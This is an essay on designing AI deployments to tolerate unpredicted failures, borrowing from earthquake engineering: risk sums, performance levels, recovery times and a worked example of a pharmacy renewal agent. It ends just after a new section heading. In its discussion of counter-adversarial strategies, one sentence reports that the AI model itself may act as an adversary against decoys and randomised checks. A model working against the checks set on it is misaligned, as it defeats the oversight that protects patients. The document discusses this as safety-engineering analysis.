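# Designing AI deployments to tolerate failures no one predicted

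## Why a list of expected failures is not enough

A safety requirement states what a product must do, or must never do, before people may rely on it. Designers usually write one by listing what can go wrong, estimating how often each failure will happen and how bad it will be, and adding safeguards until the total risk looks tolerable. This procedure works poorly for AI systems that run on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, many of which now also operate other software). These systems accept almost any input and do many different jobs, and nobody has produced a complete list of the ways one can fail, so designers need another way to write safety requirements for them.

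Earthquake engineers face a similar problem. According to FEMA's *Earthquake-Resistant Design Concepts* (2010), nobody can predict the size, place or time of a future earthquake with any certainty, or exactly how much shaking will bring a given building down. American building codes have nevertheless contained seismic rules since 1927, at first in an optional appendix. Much of what the rules require concerns the building more than the earthquake. For instance, its parts must hold together, and some must be able to bend a long way while still carrying their load.

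### A prescription service as the example

A *deployment* here means an AI model together with its tools, permissions, checks, fallbacks and the people around it. The definition includes more than the model because the other parts can fail too, and a designer can often change them faster than the model. A *disturbance* is anything, known or unknown, that interferes with a deployment's normal operation from inside or outside.

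A hypothetical pharmacy service uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, to decide 2,000 prescription renewal requests a day. The agent consults a drug-interaction database, which lists medicines that are harmful in combination. A second model checks the agent's decisions before they take effect. Four pharmacists review the cases the models pass to them, up to 100 each per day.

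The four pharmacists can therefore cover 400 cases a day, a fifth of the daily load. If the agent stopped working, they would be 1,600 cases behind by the end of the first day and 8,000 behind after five. Clearing that backlog would take all four of them twenty working days, even if the agent were back and handling every new request without their help. This calculation doesn't depend on why the agent stopped, so the result would be the same after a cyberattack, a bad software update or an unpaid bill.

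### The risk sum and its missing row

Risk analysts usually begin elsewhere. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the standard formula:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ, summed over every event i in W

W is the set of bad events that the analyst has listed, fᵢ is the expected number of times event i occurs each year, and cᵢ is the harm it does each time. Suppose the pharmacy lists two events and prices their harm in dollars. The agent renews a medicine that the patient's doctor has stopped, 50 times a year at $2,000 each. The database goes offline 4 times a year at $10,000 each. Then R is $100,000 plus $40,000, or $140,000 a year. The sum also helps the pharmacy decide which safeguards to buy. An extra check that costs $30,000 a year and halves the first kind of error saves $50,000 a year, so the pharmacy should buy it.

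Suppose that after an update the agent begins to read certain weekly doses as daily ones, and that nobody had thought of this failure. It adds nothing to R, just as if someone had proved it impossible. R also doesn't show that the list is incomplete. A team that searches hard finds more failures to list, and so reports a higher risk than a team that barely looked.

Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods built around the formula, works well where people already know which outcomes they fear and mainly need to estimate the odds. They object to using it for open-ended problems, in which nobody can list the outcomes or put defensible numbers on them, and they include systems built on language models in this group. An opponent who adapts to the defences makes the problem harder, because past frequencies are then a poor guide to future ones.

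Kaplan and Garrick (1981) discussed this complaint in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, as a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, an early probabilistic assessment of American nuclear plants. Critics argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the result can't be trusted, however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point about the method but denied that it settled the case against reactors, because whatever society builds instead will also have unlisted scenarios. The same reply applies to the pharmacy, because four tired people facing 2,000 requests a day would also fail in ways that nobody wrote down.

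To fix this, they added a row labelled "other" for all the scenarios the analyst has not thought of, and gave it a probability like the rest. They noted that analysts always have one piece of evidence about this row, namely that none of its scenarios has happened yet, because any that had would have its own row.

A clean record limits the plausible rate of unlisted failures, but that limit depends on how the failures occur. Under a common statistical rule of thumb, after n independent trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Suppose the pharmacy processes 200,000 renewals over 100 days with no failure from outside its list. If unlisted failures affect one renewal at a time, their rate is below about 3 in 200,000, or 0.03 bad decisions a day. But if they affect a whole day's work together, as a faulty update might, the record contains only 100 trials.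 The limit is then about 3 failures per 100 days, and because each one spoils 2,000 decisions, the average could be as high as 60 bad decisions a day. The analyst can't choose between these figures without already knowing how the unknown failures behave.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can then have the same value. One bad prescription renewal every day has the same average as 2,000 bad renewals on one day in 2,000. Four pharmacists can keep up with one a day, but 2,000 at once would swamp them for a week.

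Engineers have tried to measure how much risk such lists have missed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the risks that analysts knew about with those that later emerged. Just before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the risk of losing a crew was about five times what a detailed analysis would then have shown. For reactors, the Reactor Safety Study predicted one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Three occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate, and the first two came within 4,000 reactor-years, ten times that rate. Benjamin et al. judged that only Fukushima came from a risk that analysts had properly accounted for.

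Applying such a multiplier to the pharmacy's $140,000 would be better than treating the missing row as zero, but the multipliers rest on a handful of accidents, and the Shuttle's multiplier of five is itself the output of a later model. They also vary widely. The multiplier for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were built in haste, began at about ten. The American Delta rocket's began at about one, because its designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor. For the launchers that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the total risk typically halved over some 40 flights as engineers removed each cause of failure after it appeared. A deployment whose owner switches to a new model every few months may never achieve that reduction, though the owner would have to find out whether each new model benefits from the lessons of the old one, as Delta did.

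In its draft guidance on risk analyses, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, used the term "completeness" uncertainty for the gap left by failures missing from an analysis, including phenomena that nobody has yet recognised. Its revised guidance includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to deal with this uncertainty. Such a programme works whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. Outside nuclear power, analyses more often omit this uncertainty. Noam Kolt argued in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024 that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that are hard to quantify.

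Even for failures on the list, estimates of frequency may be unreliable. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, traces many of the borrowed methods to hardware, where parts wear out or break at random and manufacturers can measure how often. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur whenever the triggering conditions do, until someone changes the design. If the pharmacy's agent misreads a certain abbreviation, the failure happens as often as doctors write that abbreviation, which can jump overnight when a new clinic signs up.

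Khlaaf proposes narrowing the conditions in which a system is used until listing its possible failures becomes feasible. These conditions are called an *operational design domain*, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. The pharmacy, for example, might limit its system to adults on an unchanged dose of one of fifty common drugs. This is good practice and shortens the list considerably. It helps less with failures that arise within the permitted conditions, which could well include the misread weekly dose.

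### Strategies that need no probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier propose borrowing from fields that manage risk without good numbers. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, management and other disciplines, grouped into five overlapping classes.

Structural strategies are ways of building the system to withstand events nobody specified. They include safety margins, firebreaks that stop damage from spreading, and sacrificial parts that absorb it. Reactive strategies detect trouble early and respond; at the pharmacy, an alarm might sound when the share of approvals jumps within an hour. Formal strategies are procedures for finding risks or choosing among options, such as event-tree analysis, which traces the possible consequences of a starting event. Counter-adversarial strategies, such as decoys and randomised checks, deal with opponents who adapt. Gutfraind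 and Bier count the model itself among the possible opponents. Multi-stage strategies spread decisions over time; a developer might test a prototype under close control and learn from it before any public release.

Most of earthquake engineering falls into the structural class, which is the most direct answer to the opening question. Robust design lets engineers "dispense with determining in advance exactly how a system will be used". A lift cable with a generous safety margin holds whether the excess weight is a crowd or a piano. The designer had to decide how much extra load to allow for, and may have got it wrong, but didn't have to list the things people put in lifts.

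As evidence that the catalogue helps with AI, Gutfraind and Bier point to one earlier project, which aimed to reduce false statements by a system that answers questions from a store of documents. The reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or used another 31%. Shi and Gutfraind (2025) give the underlying counts in the project's own paper, *Sustainability-focused Generative AI Risk Mitigation Strategies*. They reviewed 111 strategies against an internal Amazon chatbot that answers questions about the environmental record of consumer electronics. The team had already used 34 of the strategies and picked out 17 more as promising.

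The 15% is the share of ideas that people who knew the product thought were worth trying. Nobody measured how many failures those 17 ideas would have prevented. Shi and Gutfraind acknowledge that the judges, who worked on the system, may have been biased, and that studying a single organisation has limits. The review did not cover security against attackers. The figures support only the modest claim that a team of software developers had overlooked a fair number of methods that are ordinary elsewhere.

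Khlaaf would dispute some of the borrowing. One of the methods that Gutfraind and Bier recommend is failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers go through the ways a system can fail and work out the effects of each. Khlaaf holds that the closely related hardware method finds only component defects and belongs inside a broader framework that examines how the whole system behaves. Part of Khlaaf's objection is to the method's use of failure rates, which Gutfraind and Bier leave out because they want the procedure only as a prompt for thought. Khlaaf still seems right about the need for a broader framework, because an analysis that starts from a list of failure modes can miss failures that aren't on the list, and one that examines parts separately will miss their interactions.

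### Three kinds of unpredicted failure

People call a failure "unpredicted" in several different situations, and a defence that works in one may be useless in another.

An earthquake in California is a known hazard of unknown size and date. Geologists can estimate how often, on average, shaking of a given strength should return to a given place. For one site in Berkeley, FEMA gives an average interval of 100 years for shaking that would accelerate a low, stiff building at 0.7 g (g is the acceleration of a falling object), 1,000 years for 2.1 g and 10,000 years for 3.7 g. Engineers call a graph of such figures a hazard curve. The pharmacy has known hazards too. Its managers know that the supplier will replace the model some day, that the database will go offline, and that a rival's closure could double the number of requests. The list has a row for each of these hazards but doesn't give their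 sizes, and nobody has the long records needed to draw their hazard curves.

A hidden weakness in a trusted part is harder to plan for, because people don't look for flaws in what they trust. The best-known seismic example is the steel frames whose welded joints cracked in the 1994 Northridge earthquake, near Los Angeles. At the pharmacy, the interaction database might lack a newly approved drug. The agent checks whether the new drug conflicts with the patient's other medicines, finds no warning, and concludes that the combination is safe. A diligent analyst may well have listed "database gives a wrong answer", but with a frequency near zero, since the database had always been right about the drugs it contained. Kolt makes a corresponding point about AI models, that people observe only the capabilities and safety risks they test for.

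An unforeseen interaction can cause harm even when each part works as intended. For example, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank to comply with a directive against Freon. More foam then broke off and struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimated risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%. Foam later punctured the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Benjamin and colleagues argue that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such interactions, and that tests of the complete vehicle in real flight conditions cost too much to repeat often enough.

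Safeguards can also interact. Suppose the second model sends 15% of renewals to the pharmacists, and a new database alarm, installed after an incident, also sends 15%. Either alone would produce 300 cases a day, which is within the 400 the pharmacists can handle. But if the two pick out different patients, the pharmacists receive 600 cases, fall behind on the first day and begin to skim. Although each safeguard is sound by itself, together they weaken the human check that both depend on. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge this limitation of their own approach, noting that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened in the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.

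Accidents often combine known hazards, hidden weaknesses and unforeseen interactions, so distinguishing between them is more useful for choosing defences than for classifying accidents. Past records help with known hazards but much less with the other two, where a longer list mostly reflects what its writers could imagine. For those, it is more productive to ask what the rest of the deployment would do if a given part were missing or wrong, whatever the reason.

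### How an earthquake loads a building

Wind pushes on a building from outside, while an earthquake moves the ground beneath it. The building's mass lags behind the ground, much as a standing passenger lurches when a bus pulls away. This creates an *inertial force*, equal to mass times acceleration, in every floor and wall. Each must pass that force down to the ground through connections strong enough to carry it.

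The same ground shaking affects buildings differently depending on their natural period, the time a building takes to sway once back and forth. This is a few tenths of a second for a low building and several seconds for a tower. By FEMA's figures, the 1940 earthquake in California's Imperial Valley would have subjected buildings at the recording site to an acceleration of about 0.7 g if their period was a second or less, and 0.1 g or less if it was above three seconds.

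An earthquake can push on a building much harder than wind does. In *Fundamentals*, a set of training slides on the 2020 edition of the US seismic provisions, Harris (2022) works through a building 120 feet long, 90 feet wide and 62.5 feet high. Wind pushes on its long side with 406 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force) and on its short side with 304. To stay *elastic*, meaning to spring back to its original shape undamaged, the building would have to resist 2,592 kips from the earthquake in either direction. That is six to nine times the wind force and, at the density Harris assumes, 48% of the building's weight applied sideways, so hardly any owner could afford to build for it.

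*Yielding* saves the building. Past a certain force, steel stretches a great deal but keeps carrying load. If a steel paper clip is bent too far to spring back, it stays bent, but it doesn't snap and it still resists the fingers. Bare masonry and concrete crack or crush instead, so builders embed steel bars that yield first and protect the brittle material around them. Yielding also limits force, because a part that yields at 500 kips cannot pass on much more than that to its neighbours.

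Harris illustrates the effect with a frame in a simulated earthquake. The frame begins to yield once it has moved 0.91 inches sideways. It eventually moves 4.79 inches, more than five times as far, while the force in it never exceeds 542 kips. The frame survives only if it can repeat such movements many times without losing strength, which depends on careful detailing of its joints. Even then, the building suffers considerable damage to its structure and contents.

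According to FEMA, engineers know how to design buildings that would survive the most intense shaking with little damage. But most buildings would never repay the extra cost, because many stand for about fifty years, and even in the most dangerous parts of the United States, earthquakes that cause widespread damage are often a century or more apart. The seismic provisions are therefore meant to keep ordinary buildings from collapsing. They allow a roughly 10% chance that a building will partly or wholly collapse in the rarest shaking they cover, which occurs at most American sites about once in 2,500 years. Over fifty years, the chance of collapse from shaking of any strength should be 1% or less.

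The calculation behind that 1% is a risk sum in a different arrangement. Engineers take the hazard curve for the site and combine it with a *fragility curve*, which gives the probability that the building reaches a certain state of damage, here collapse, at each strength of shaking:

yearly chance of collapse ≈ Σ (yearly frequency of shaking of strength a) × (chance of collapse at strength a)

Each row in this sum is a strength of shaking, not a specific failure such as the third weld on the east side breaking. The fragility curve combines the effects of bad workmanship, weak materials and errors in the engineers' models, which make its slope more gradual. An engineer can therefore specify what the building must withstand without knowing which joint will fail.

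Seismic design removes the need to list every failure inside a building, but it still depends on probability. It relies on records of faults and past earthquakes, and AI deployments have no equivalent records. The standard fragility curve in the calculation above is also partly an assumption, because the drafters set it to give a 10% chance of collapse at the rarest shaking. Unlike an earthquake, an AI agent may also adapt to the defences set against it.

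The comparison suggests that the pharmacy should accept some kinds of damage but not others. In a severe disturbance, routine renewals could arrive days late, but dangerous ones should not go out at all, and a patient who needs insulin tonight should still get it. The table pairs each of the main seismic ideas with a counterpart for AI deployments. These pairings are proposals inferred from building practice, not established rules for AI.

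| Seismic idea | What it asks of a building | Proposed counterpart in an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance levels | State the condition in which a disturbance may leave the building | State which services must continue, and how soon the others must return |
| Assumed loss | Suppose that a part has failed, whatever the cause, and show that the rest copes | Suppose that the agent, the checking model or the database has gone or is wrong, and show that urgent renewals still reach patients safely |
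| Ductility | Go on carrying load after damage has begun | Go on giving essential service, more slowly or to fewer people |
| Capacity design | Choose which parts give way first and make the others outlast them | Let automatic approval give way first, and make the means of stopping it outlast every other part |
| Redundancy | Provide more than one way to carry a load | Provide more than one way to decide a renewal, without a shared weakness |
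| Testing to failure | Load a specimen until it breaks and record how it broke | Remove or corrupt parts in stages until essential service fails |
| Code revision | Survey the damage after an earthquake and change the rules | Investigate incidents and change the requirements for similar deployments |

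## Performance levels: stating what must still hold after a failure

Someone has to choose what kind of rule to write before the pharmacy can say which damage it will accept. A *prescriptive* rule specifies what to build, such as a second model that checks every renewal. A *process* rule lists steps that people must follow. For example, staff must run each update on 500 old cases and record the results before it goes live. A *performance* rule sets an outcome and lets the designer decide how to achieve it. For example, the regulator could require that urgent renewals reach patients the same day, whatever has broken.

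Prescriptive rules are the easiest to enforce because the required detail is either there or it isn't. According to the National Academies' *Performance-Based Seismic Bridge Design* (2013), this suits construction contracts, since an inspector can check the work while the contractor is still on site and waiting for the last payment. Nobody can check in the same way how a bridge will behave in a future earthquake. But many prescriptive rules, perhaps most, were written because something had failed, so they work best against failures that people have seen.

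A performance rule can cover failures nobody has seen if the outcome it requires is clear enough to test. New Zealand introduced performance rules for house building in 1991, when stucco and adobe finishes were popular. Houses began to leak, and by the early 2000s the country had a crisis. The government then defined the required performance more closely and tightened inspection. "The agent must be safe" would be a similarly vague rule, because two inspectors at the pharmacy could disagree about whether the agent complied. The National Academies suggest using performance requirements to control specific ways of failing, and prescriptive rules wherever the required performance is unclear.

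### Levels of damage and sizes of earthquake

Earthquake engineers make the outcome testable by defining a few states, called *performance levels*, in which an earthquake may leave a building. ASCE 41, the American standard for assessing and strengthening existing buildings, has four. Seismosoft's *Performance Requirements (ASCE)*, a help page for structural software, lists them as Operational, Immediate Occupancy, Life Safety and Collapse Prevention. An Operational building has no damage worth repairing.

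At *Immediate Occupancy*, damage is light. The structure keeps most or all of its strength and much of its stiffness, so people can stay in the building. At *Life Safety*, the structure needs significant repairs but is still well short of collapse. At *Collapse Prevention*, the building is barely standing, and any further sideways movement could bring it down. *Structural Performance Levels*, a table of definitions for American military buildings, lists Collapse Prevention as unacceptable for new buildings. It also defines *Safe Egress*, where the structure is sound but the building's essential functions are too disrupted for people to return immediately.

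To turn a performance level into a requirement, engineers pair it with a strength of shaking, because almost any building will meet Immediate Occupancy in a minor tremor but fail to in a strong enough earthquake. The pair is called a *performance objective*. An example is the Basic Safety Objective in FEMA's *Seismic Rehabilitation Prestandard*, which put earlier guidelines for strengthening buildings into mandatory language. According to GSA, which manages US government buildings, this objective requires a building to achieve both Life Safety in shaking that has a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years and Collapse Prevention in stronger shaking that has a 2% chance in the same period.

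Engineers often restate these percentages as *return periods*, the average time between shakings of at least a given strength. If such shakings occur independently, at a steady average rate of one every T years, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T), so T = −t / ln(1 − P)

For a 10% chance in 50 years, the return period T is 50 / 0.10536, or about 475 years. For a 2% chance, T is 50 / 0.02020, or about 2,475 years. Dividing 50 by 0.10 gives 500, which is slightly too long because it ignores that some 50-year periods contain more than one such earthquake. An earthquake with a return period of 475 years has about a 0.2% chance of occurring in any year, however long it has been since the last one, and there is a 37% chance that none occurs in 475 years.

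### From shaking to losses

An owner usually wants to know more than whether the building would reach Life Safety. In *A Framework Methodology for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, Moehle and Deierlein (2004) set out a way to calculate the financial losses, downtime and deaths that earthquakes would cause. They wanted to correct faults in the methods of the 1990s. Engineers using those methods had relied on simplified calculations, many of which treated the shaking as a steady push or ignored yielding. The engineers had also linked movement to damage through an inconsistent mix of laboratory tests, computer models and judgement. Above all, they had assumed that the whole building performed as badly as its worst component.

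Rating a building by its worst component hides the building's overall chance of collapse, which its owner needs to know. STRUCTURE magazine's *Advancing First-Generation Performance-Based Seismic Design for Steel Buildings* makes this criticism of the 2017 edition of ASCE 41, in which each component still simply passes or fails. If one beam in twenty fails the check for Collapse Prevention, an engineer can't tell from that result whether the building's chance of collapse is above or below the 10% target, because that depends on how much load the other beams can take over.

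The pharmacy could make the same mistake. If it rated the whole service by its worst component, it would count the service as failed whenever the tool that texts patients broke down, even though everyone could still get the right medicine. Component ratings can also overstate how well the service works. The two safeguards that together sent the pharmacists 600 cases a day would each have passed a separate test.

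Moehle and Deierlein replaced the single rating with a chain of four analyses:

1. *Hazard analysis* estimates how often shaking of each strength will occur at the site. The result is an intensity measure (IM), such as the peak acceleration of the ground.
2. *Structural analysis* simulates how the building would respond. The result is an engineering demand parameter (EDP), such as drift, the distance one floor moves sideways relative to the next, divided by the height of the storey.
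3. *Damage analysis* converts movement into a damage measure (DM). For a plasterboard partition the states are small cracks, which need filler and paint; wide cracks, which need new boards; and a bent metal frame, which means replacing the partition.
4. *Loss analysis* converts damage into decision variables (DV): repair cost, downtime and casualties.

Each analysis after the first gives probabilities that depend on the previous result. A triple integral joins them:

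ν(DV) = ∭ G(DV|DM) dG(DM|EDP) dG(EDP|IM) dλ(IM)

Here λ(IM), the hazard curve, is the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than IM. G(EDP|IM) is the probability that the building's response exceeds a certain value, given shaking of strength IM, and the other two G terms work the same way. The result, ν(DV), is the yearly frequency of losses above a chosen amount, such as six months of closure.

An integral is a sum over very small steps, so a few large steps can approximate it with simple arithmetic. In this invented example, an office block experiences moderate shaking once in 100 years, with a 10% chance of large drift, and severe shaking once in 1,000 years, with a 60% chance. Large drift therefore occurs 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0016 times a year. It has a 50% chance of wrecking the lifts and wiring, and that damage has an 80% chance of closing the office for more than six months.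 Such closures therefore occur 0.0016 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.00064 times a year, or about once in 1,560 years.

The multiplication is valid only if each result depends on the one immediately before it and on nothing earlier. In the office, the damage to the lifts must depend on the drift and not also on the kind of earthquake that caused it. This assumption would be doubtful at the pharmacy, where one bad update might both cause wrong decisions and disable the alarm meant to limit the damage.

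Loss also depends on what people use the building for. Replacing 90% of the air conditioning may cost about the same in many kinds of building, but Moehle and Deierlein point out that a hospital without it would have to stop work, while an office might carry on. Similarly, a model update that forces a pharmacy to close might only inconvenience a company that uses the same model to draft advertisements. The acceptable state therefore has to be set for each deployment, because a model's developer can't set one that suits every customer.

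### Functional recovery

Building codes designed mainly to prevent collapse don't guarantee that a building will be usable afterwards. FEMA quotes California's structural engineers, who wrote in 1999 that their requirements were "not to limit damage, maintain functions, or provide for easy repair".

Heintz, Kersting and colleagues (2021) explain why this is too little in *Recommended Options for Improving the Built Environment for Post-Earthquake Reoccupancy*, a report Congress requested from FEMA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It cites an estimate that a large earthquake would leave 20% to 40% of modern, code-compliant buildings in the affected region unfit to occupy, with repairs taking months or years. Another estimate is that 15% to 20% would not be worth repairing. Something like this happened in Christchurch, New Zealand, after a series of earthquakes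 began in 2010. The National Academies judged that the city had largely achieved life safety, because only a few buildings collapsed, but a large share of its buildings became unusable and needed replacing.

*Resilient Seismic Design for Functional Recovery Using Prescriptive and Non-Prescriptive Design Methods* (Haselton, Cook and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of a hypothetical 40-storey steel tower in San Francisco, one built in 1975 and the other to the current code. In the strongest shaking the code considers, the modern version had a 0.2% chance of complete collapse, compared with 2% for the older one. After shaking expected once every 475 years on average, its repairs cost 5% of the building's value, compared with 15%. But the time needed to get the building working again fell only from slightly more than a year to slightly less, and engineers have begun to call such buildings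 "safe but disposable".

Extra strength hardly shortened the closure. The code already divides the strength a building would otherwise need by six or eight, so a building 50% stronger than the code requires still suffers plenty of damage. The cooling plant and electrical controls were among the most frequent causes of closure, and the lifts often contributed. The tower could recover quickly when the designers made it stiffer and strengthened those parts. Arranging finance in advance and keeping an engineer and a contractor on retainer also helped. These figures are estimates from software belonging to the team's own company, and a real tower could behave differently, but the overall pattern matches what happened in Christchurch.

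Heintz and colleagues define two further performance levels for the recovery period. *Reoccupancy* means that people can safely re-enter a building and shelter there, even if little in it works. *Functional recovery* means that the building can again support its basic intended functions, though not everything it supported before the earthquake. For example, a school can hold classes while its auditorium is shut, and a restaurant can open with fewer tables. According to STRUCTURE magazine, a coffee business took down its damaged ceiling after a 2018 earthquake near Anchorage, Alaska, and carried on the next day.

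Either level becomes an objective once someone specifies an acceptable recovery time and the earthquake it applies to. Designers of two new schools in Beaverton, Oregon, aimed to open them as shelters within 72 hours of an earthquake and as schools within 30 days. A study put the extra cost at less than 2% over ordinary seismic design. Upgrading an existing building can add ten times as much, which is a good reason to choose recovery times before construction starts.

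American codes have been slow to follow. *Advances in Design for Improved Seismic Performance*, by Oliver and Cobeen, describes design rules that a committee spent about three years drafting, starting in late 2022. Designers would assign each building to one of five categories according to the service it provides to the community, and then mainly limit how far it can sway. The draft combines all three kinds of rule, with a prescriptive procedure, a performance procedure, and process requirements such as a functional recovery coordinator, site walkthroughs and more inspections.

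The draft is only an optional appendix, which the committee proposed for the 2026 edition of the national seismic provisions and then for ASCE 7-28, the next edition of the standard that sets design loads. *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions* (2024), a conference notice from the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, lists the 2030 International Building Code as the expected next step. The 2027 code, which NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports as final, is therefore too early to include the draft. The recovery times are not settled either. *Advancing Functional Recovery Performance Targets* (Arendt, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 experts met in 2024 to improve the proposed targets, which are still in development. The Applied Technology Council's *FEMA P-58 Enhancement* describes the method for estimating recovery times as preliminary. Housing in California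 may face a further delay because the state has put a six-year moratorium on new residential building standards (California Building Standards Commission, *2025 Legislative Changes*, 2025). New Zealand's published guidance on low-damage design is also voluntary.

### A performance matrix for the pharmacy

The American drafters divided their work among five groups, covering terms, categories, recovery times, prescriptive provisions and hazard levels (Molina Hutt, 2025, *Seismic design for functional recovery performance*). The pharmacy has to settle most of the same things. The definitions and times below are illustrations inferred from building practice, and no AI standard prescribes them.

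Call a renewal *urgent* if the patient will run out within two days of a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Suppose that a tenth of requests, 200 a day, are urgent. The pharmacy then needs three levels:

- In the *holding state*, pharmacists decide urgent requests on the day they arrive, and routine ones may wait. This corresponds roughly to Life Safety.
- In *basic service*, the pharmacy decides every new request on the day it arrives, but it may still have a backlog, and pharmacists may be doing some of the agent's work. This corresponds to functional recovery.
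- In *full service*, every part works again and the backlog has gone.

| Disturbance | Lowest permitted state | What must still hold | Basic service within | Full service within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong decision | Full service | A pharmacist corrects the decision and reaches the patient within 24 hours of its discovery | No interruption | No interruption |
| One drug class wrong for a day (100 decisions) | Holding state for that class only | Automatic approval of that class stops within an hour of discovery, and pharmacists re-examine all 100 decisions within a day | 1 day | 7 days |
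| Agent wholly unusable | Holding state | Pharmacists decide all 200 urgent requests each day | 3 days | 15 days |
| Agent and checker wrong together for a day (up to 2,000 decisions) | Holding state | All automatic approval stops within an hour of discovery, and pharmacists decide urgent requests and re-examine the 200 riskiest decisions within a day | 10 days | 30 days |

The four pharmacists can only just meet the time limits set for losing the agent. Three days without it leave a backlog of 4,800 requests, which they can clear by day 15 if the agent then handles every new request. Each further day of outage would add four days to the catch-up, so an owner who promises full service within 15 days must restore or replace the agent within three.

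The four pharmacists can't meet the times in the last row. Each day they would decide 200 urgent requests and re-examine 200 old decisions, so checking all 2,000 would take the full ten days. Meanwhile, 18,000 routine requests would pile up, at 1,800 a day. Clearing those at 400 a day would take another 45 days, so full service would return on day 55. Finishing by day 30 would mean clearing 900 a day, which takes nine pharmacists. The owner could arrange in advance to borrow five from another firm, much as the tower's owner kept a contractor on retainer. Otherwise the owner must promise less or give the agent fewer requests to decide.

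For some harms, no recovery time is acceptable. Reaching the patient within 24 hours is reasonable after a wrong dose of hay fever tablets, but not when a single dose can kill. If the pharmacy can't name an acceptable state after one wrong decision about a drug, the agent shouldn't approve that drug alone.

Most of these time limits also start at discovery, which may come late. When the agent and the checker are both wrong about an approval, neither will flag it. Suppose the pharmacists review 30 randomly chosen approvals a day and always recognise a bad one. If a tenth of approvals are wrong, the chance that a day's sample contains none of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is 74%. A complete matrix would therefore also limit how long each disturbance may go unnoticed, and the owner would have to pay for enough checking to meet that limit.

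Heintz and colleagues would base minimum recovery times on the interests of the whole community, leaving owners free to aim for faster recovery. That seems right for the pharmacy too, since patients bear most of the harm from a delay. Experience also affects which times people choose. The National Academies report that after the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan, engineers who had lived through it wanted better performance than those who hadn't, and gave longer and more realistic estimates of repair times. Managers who have never run the pharmacy without its agent may well be too optimistic.

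Even with an agreed recovery time, people can disagree about what counts as recovery. STRUCTURE magazine asks whether a building with one working staircase and a broken lift is ready for reoccupancy when some of its users can't climb stairs. A pharmacy that switches to telephone requests during an outage has a similar problem, because deaf patients may be unable to phone. Its definition of basic service has to cover all the people who depend on it, or the pharmacy could meet its target while leaving some of them without medicine.

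### What remains without a hazard curve

Unlike the seismic objectives, the matrix gives no frequency for each disturbance, because the pharmacy lacks the records needed to build a hazard curve. By 2004, the earthquake database that Moehle and Deierlein describe already held more than 1,500 records from 143 earthquakes. Without λ(IM), the triple integral can't be evaluated. The agent and checker might fail together once in ten years or once in a thousand, a hundredfold difference in expected harm per year.

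Hazard curves are less certain than they look. Moehle and Deierlein acknowledged large scatter in the data and gaps for some combinations of fault, magnitude and distance. The fault that set off the Christchurch earthquakes was unknown beforehand, so no one's calculations can have included it separately. Still, an uncertain curve gives an engineer some idea of how strong to make a building. The pharmacy's designers don't have even that, except for familiar events such as database outages, which they can count.

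The rest of the integral is still usable because it doesn't depend on how often the agent fails. If someone specifies the disturbance, a team can still find out how the deployment responds, what damage follows and how long recovery takes. For example, it could switch the agent off on a quiet day and count the requests that pile up. With enough such trials, it might draw a fragility curve. The recovery times don't depend on how often the agent fails either, nor does the ranking of acceptable states, which expresses what people want from the service.

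Decision-makers may not miss the annual probabilities much. Moehle and Deierlein's research centre first expressed losses as yearly probabilities, then learned from the groups it consulted that many decision-makers would have little or no interest in them. It considered instead stating the likely loss in a single scenario, as each row of the matrix does. However, an engineer can usually say how likely an earthquake scenario is, while the pharmacy's designers can't do so for their scenarios.

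Ranking the disturbances is harder than ranking the states. Engineers can compare earthquakes at a site fairly well by the strength of shaking, although Moehle and Deierlein were looking for measures that would predict damage better. For the pharmacy, the number of affected decisions is a much cruder measure, because a hundred wrong renewals of a blood thinner are worse than a thousand late renewals of a skin cream. The order of the rows therefore depends on clinical judgement, and a pharmacist should be able to challenge it.

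Performance levels don't provide an annual probability of harm. Without one, the pharmacy can't state a patient's yearly risk of injury, compare its agent with human pharmacists on that basis, or show that a serious failure is rare enough to ignore. It also can't work out directly whether a safeguard is worth the money, but it can calculate a break-even point. Suppose that keeping five pharmacists on standby costs $50,000 a year and would prevent $500,000 of harm each time the agent and checker fail together. The arrangement pays for itself if they fail together more often than once every ten years. Nobody knows the true frequency, but managers can discuss whether once in ten years is plausible for a system that has been running for six months.

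A hazard curve also helps engineers decide which earthquakes to leave out. They can omit one expected once in 100,000 years because they have reason to think it is that rare. The pharmacy has no comparable reason for leaving a disturbance out of its matrix or stopping at four rows. Its designers can instead start with the parts of the deployment and suppose that each one has failed. Structural engineers already do this for threats whose frequency they can't estimate.

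## Requirements that assume a failure without naming its cause

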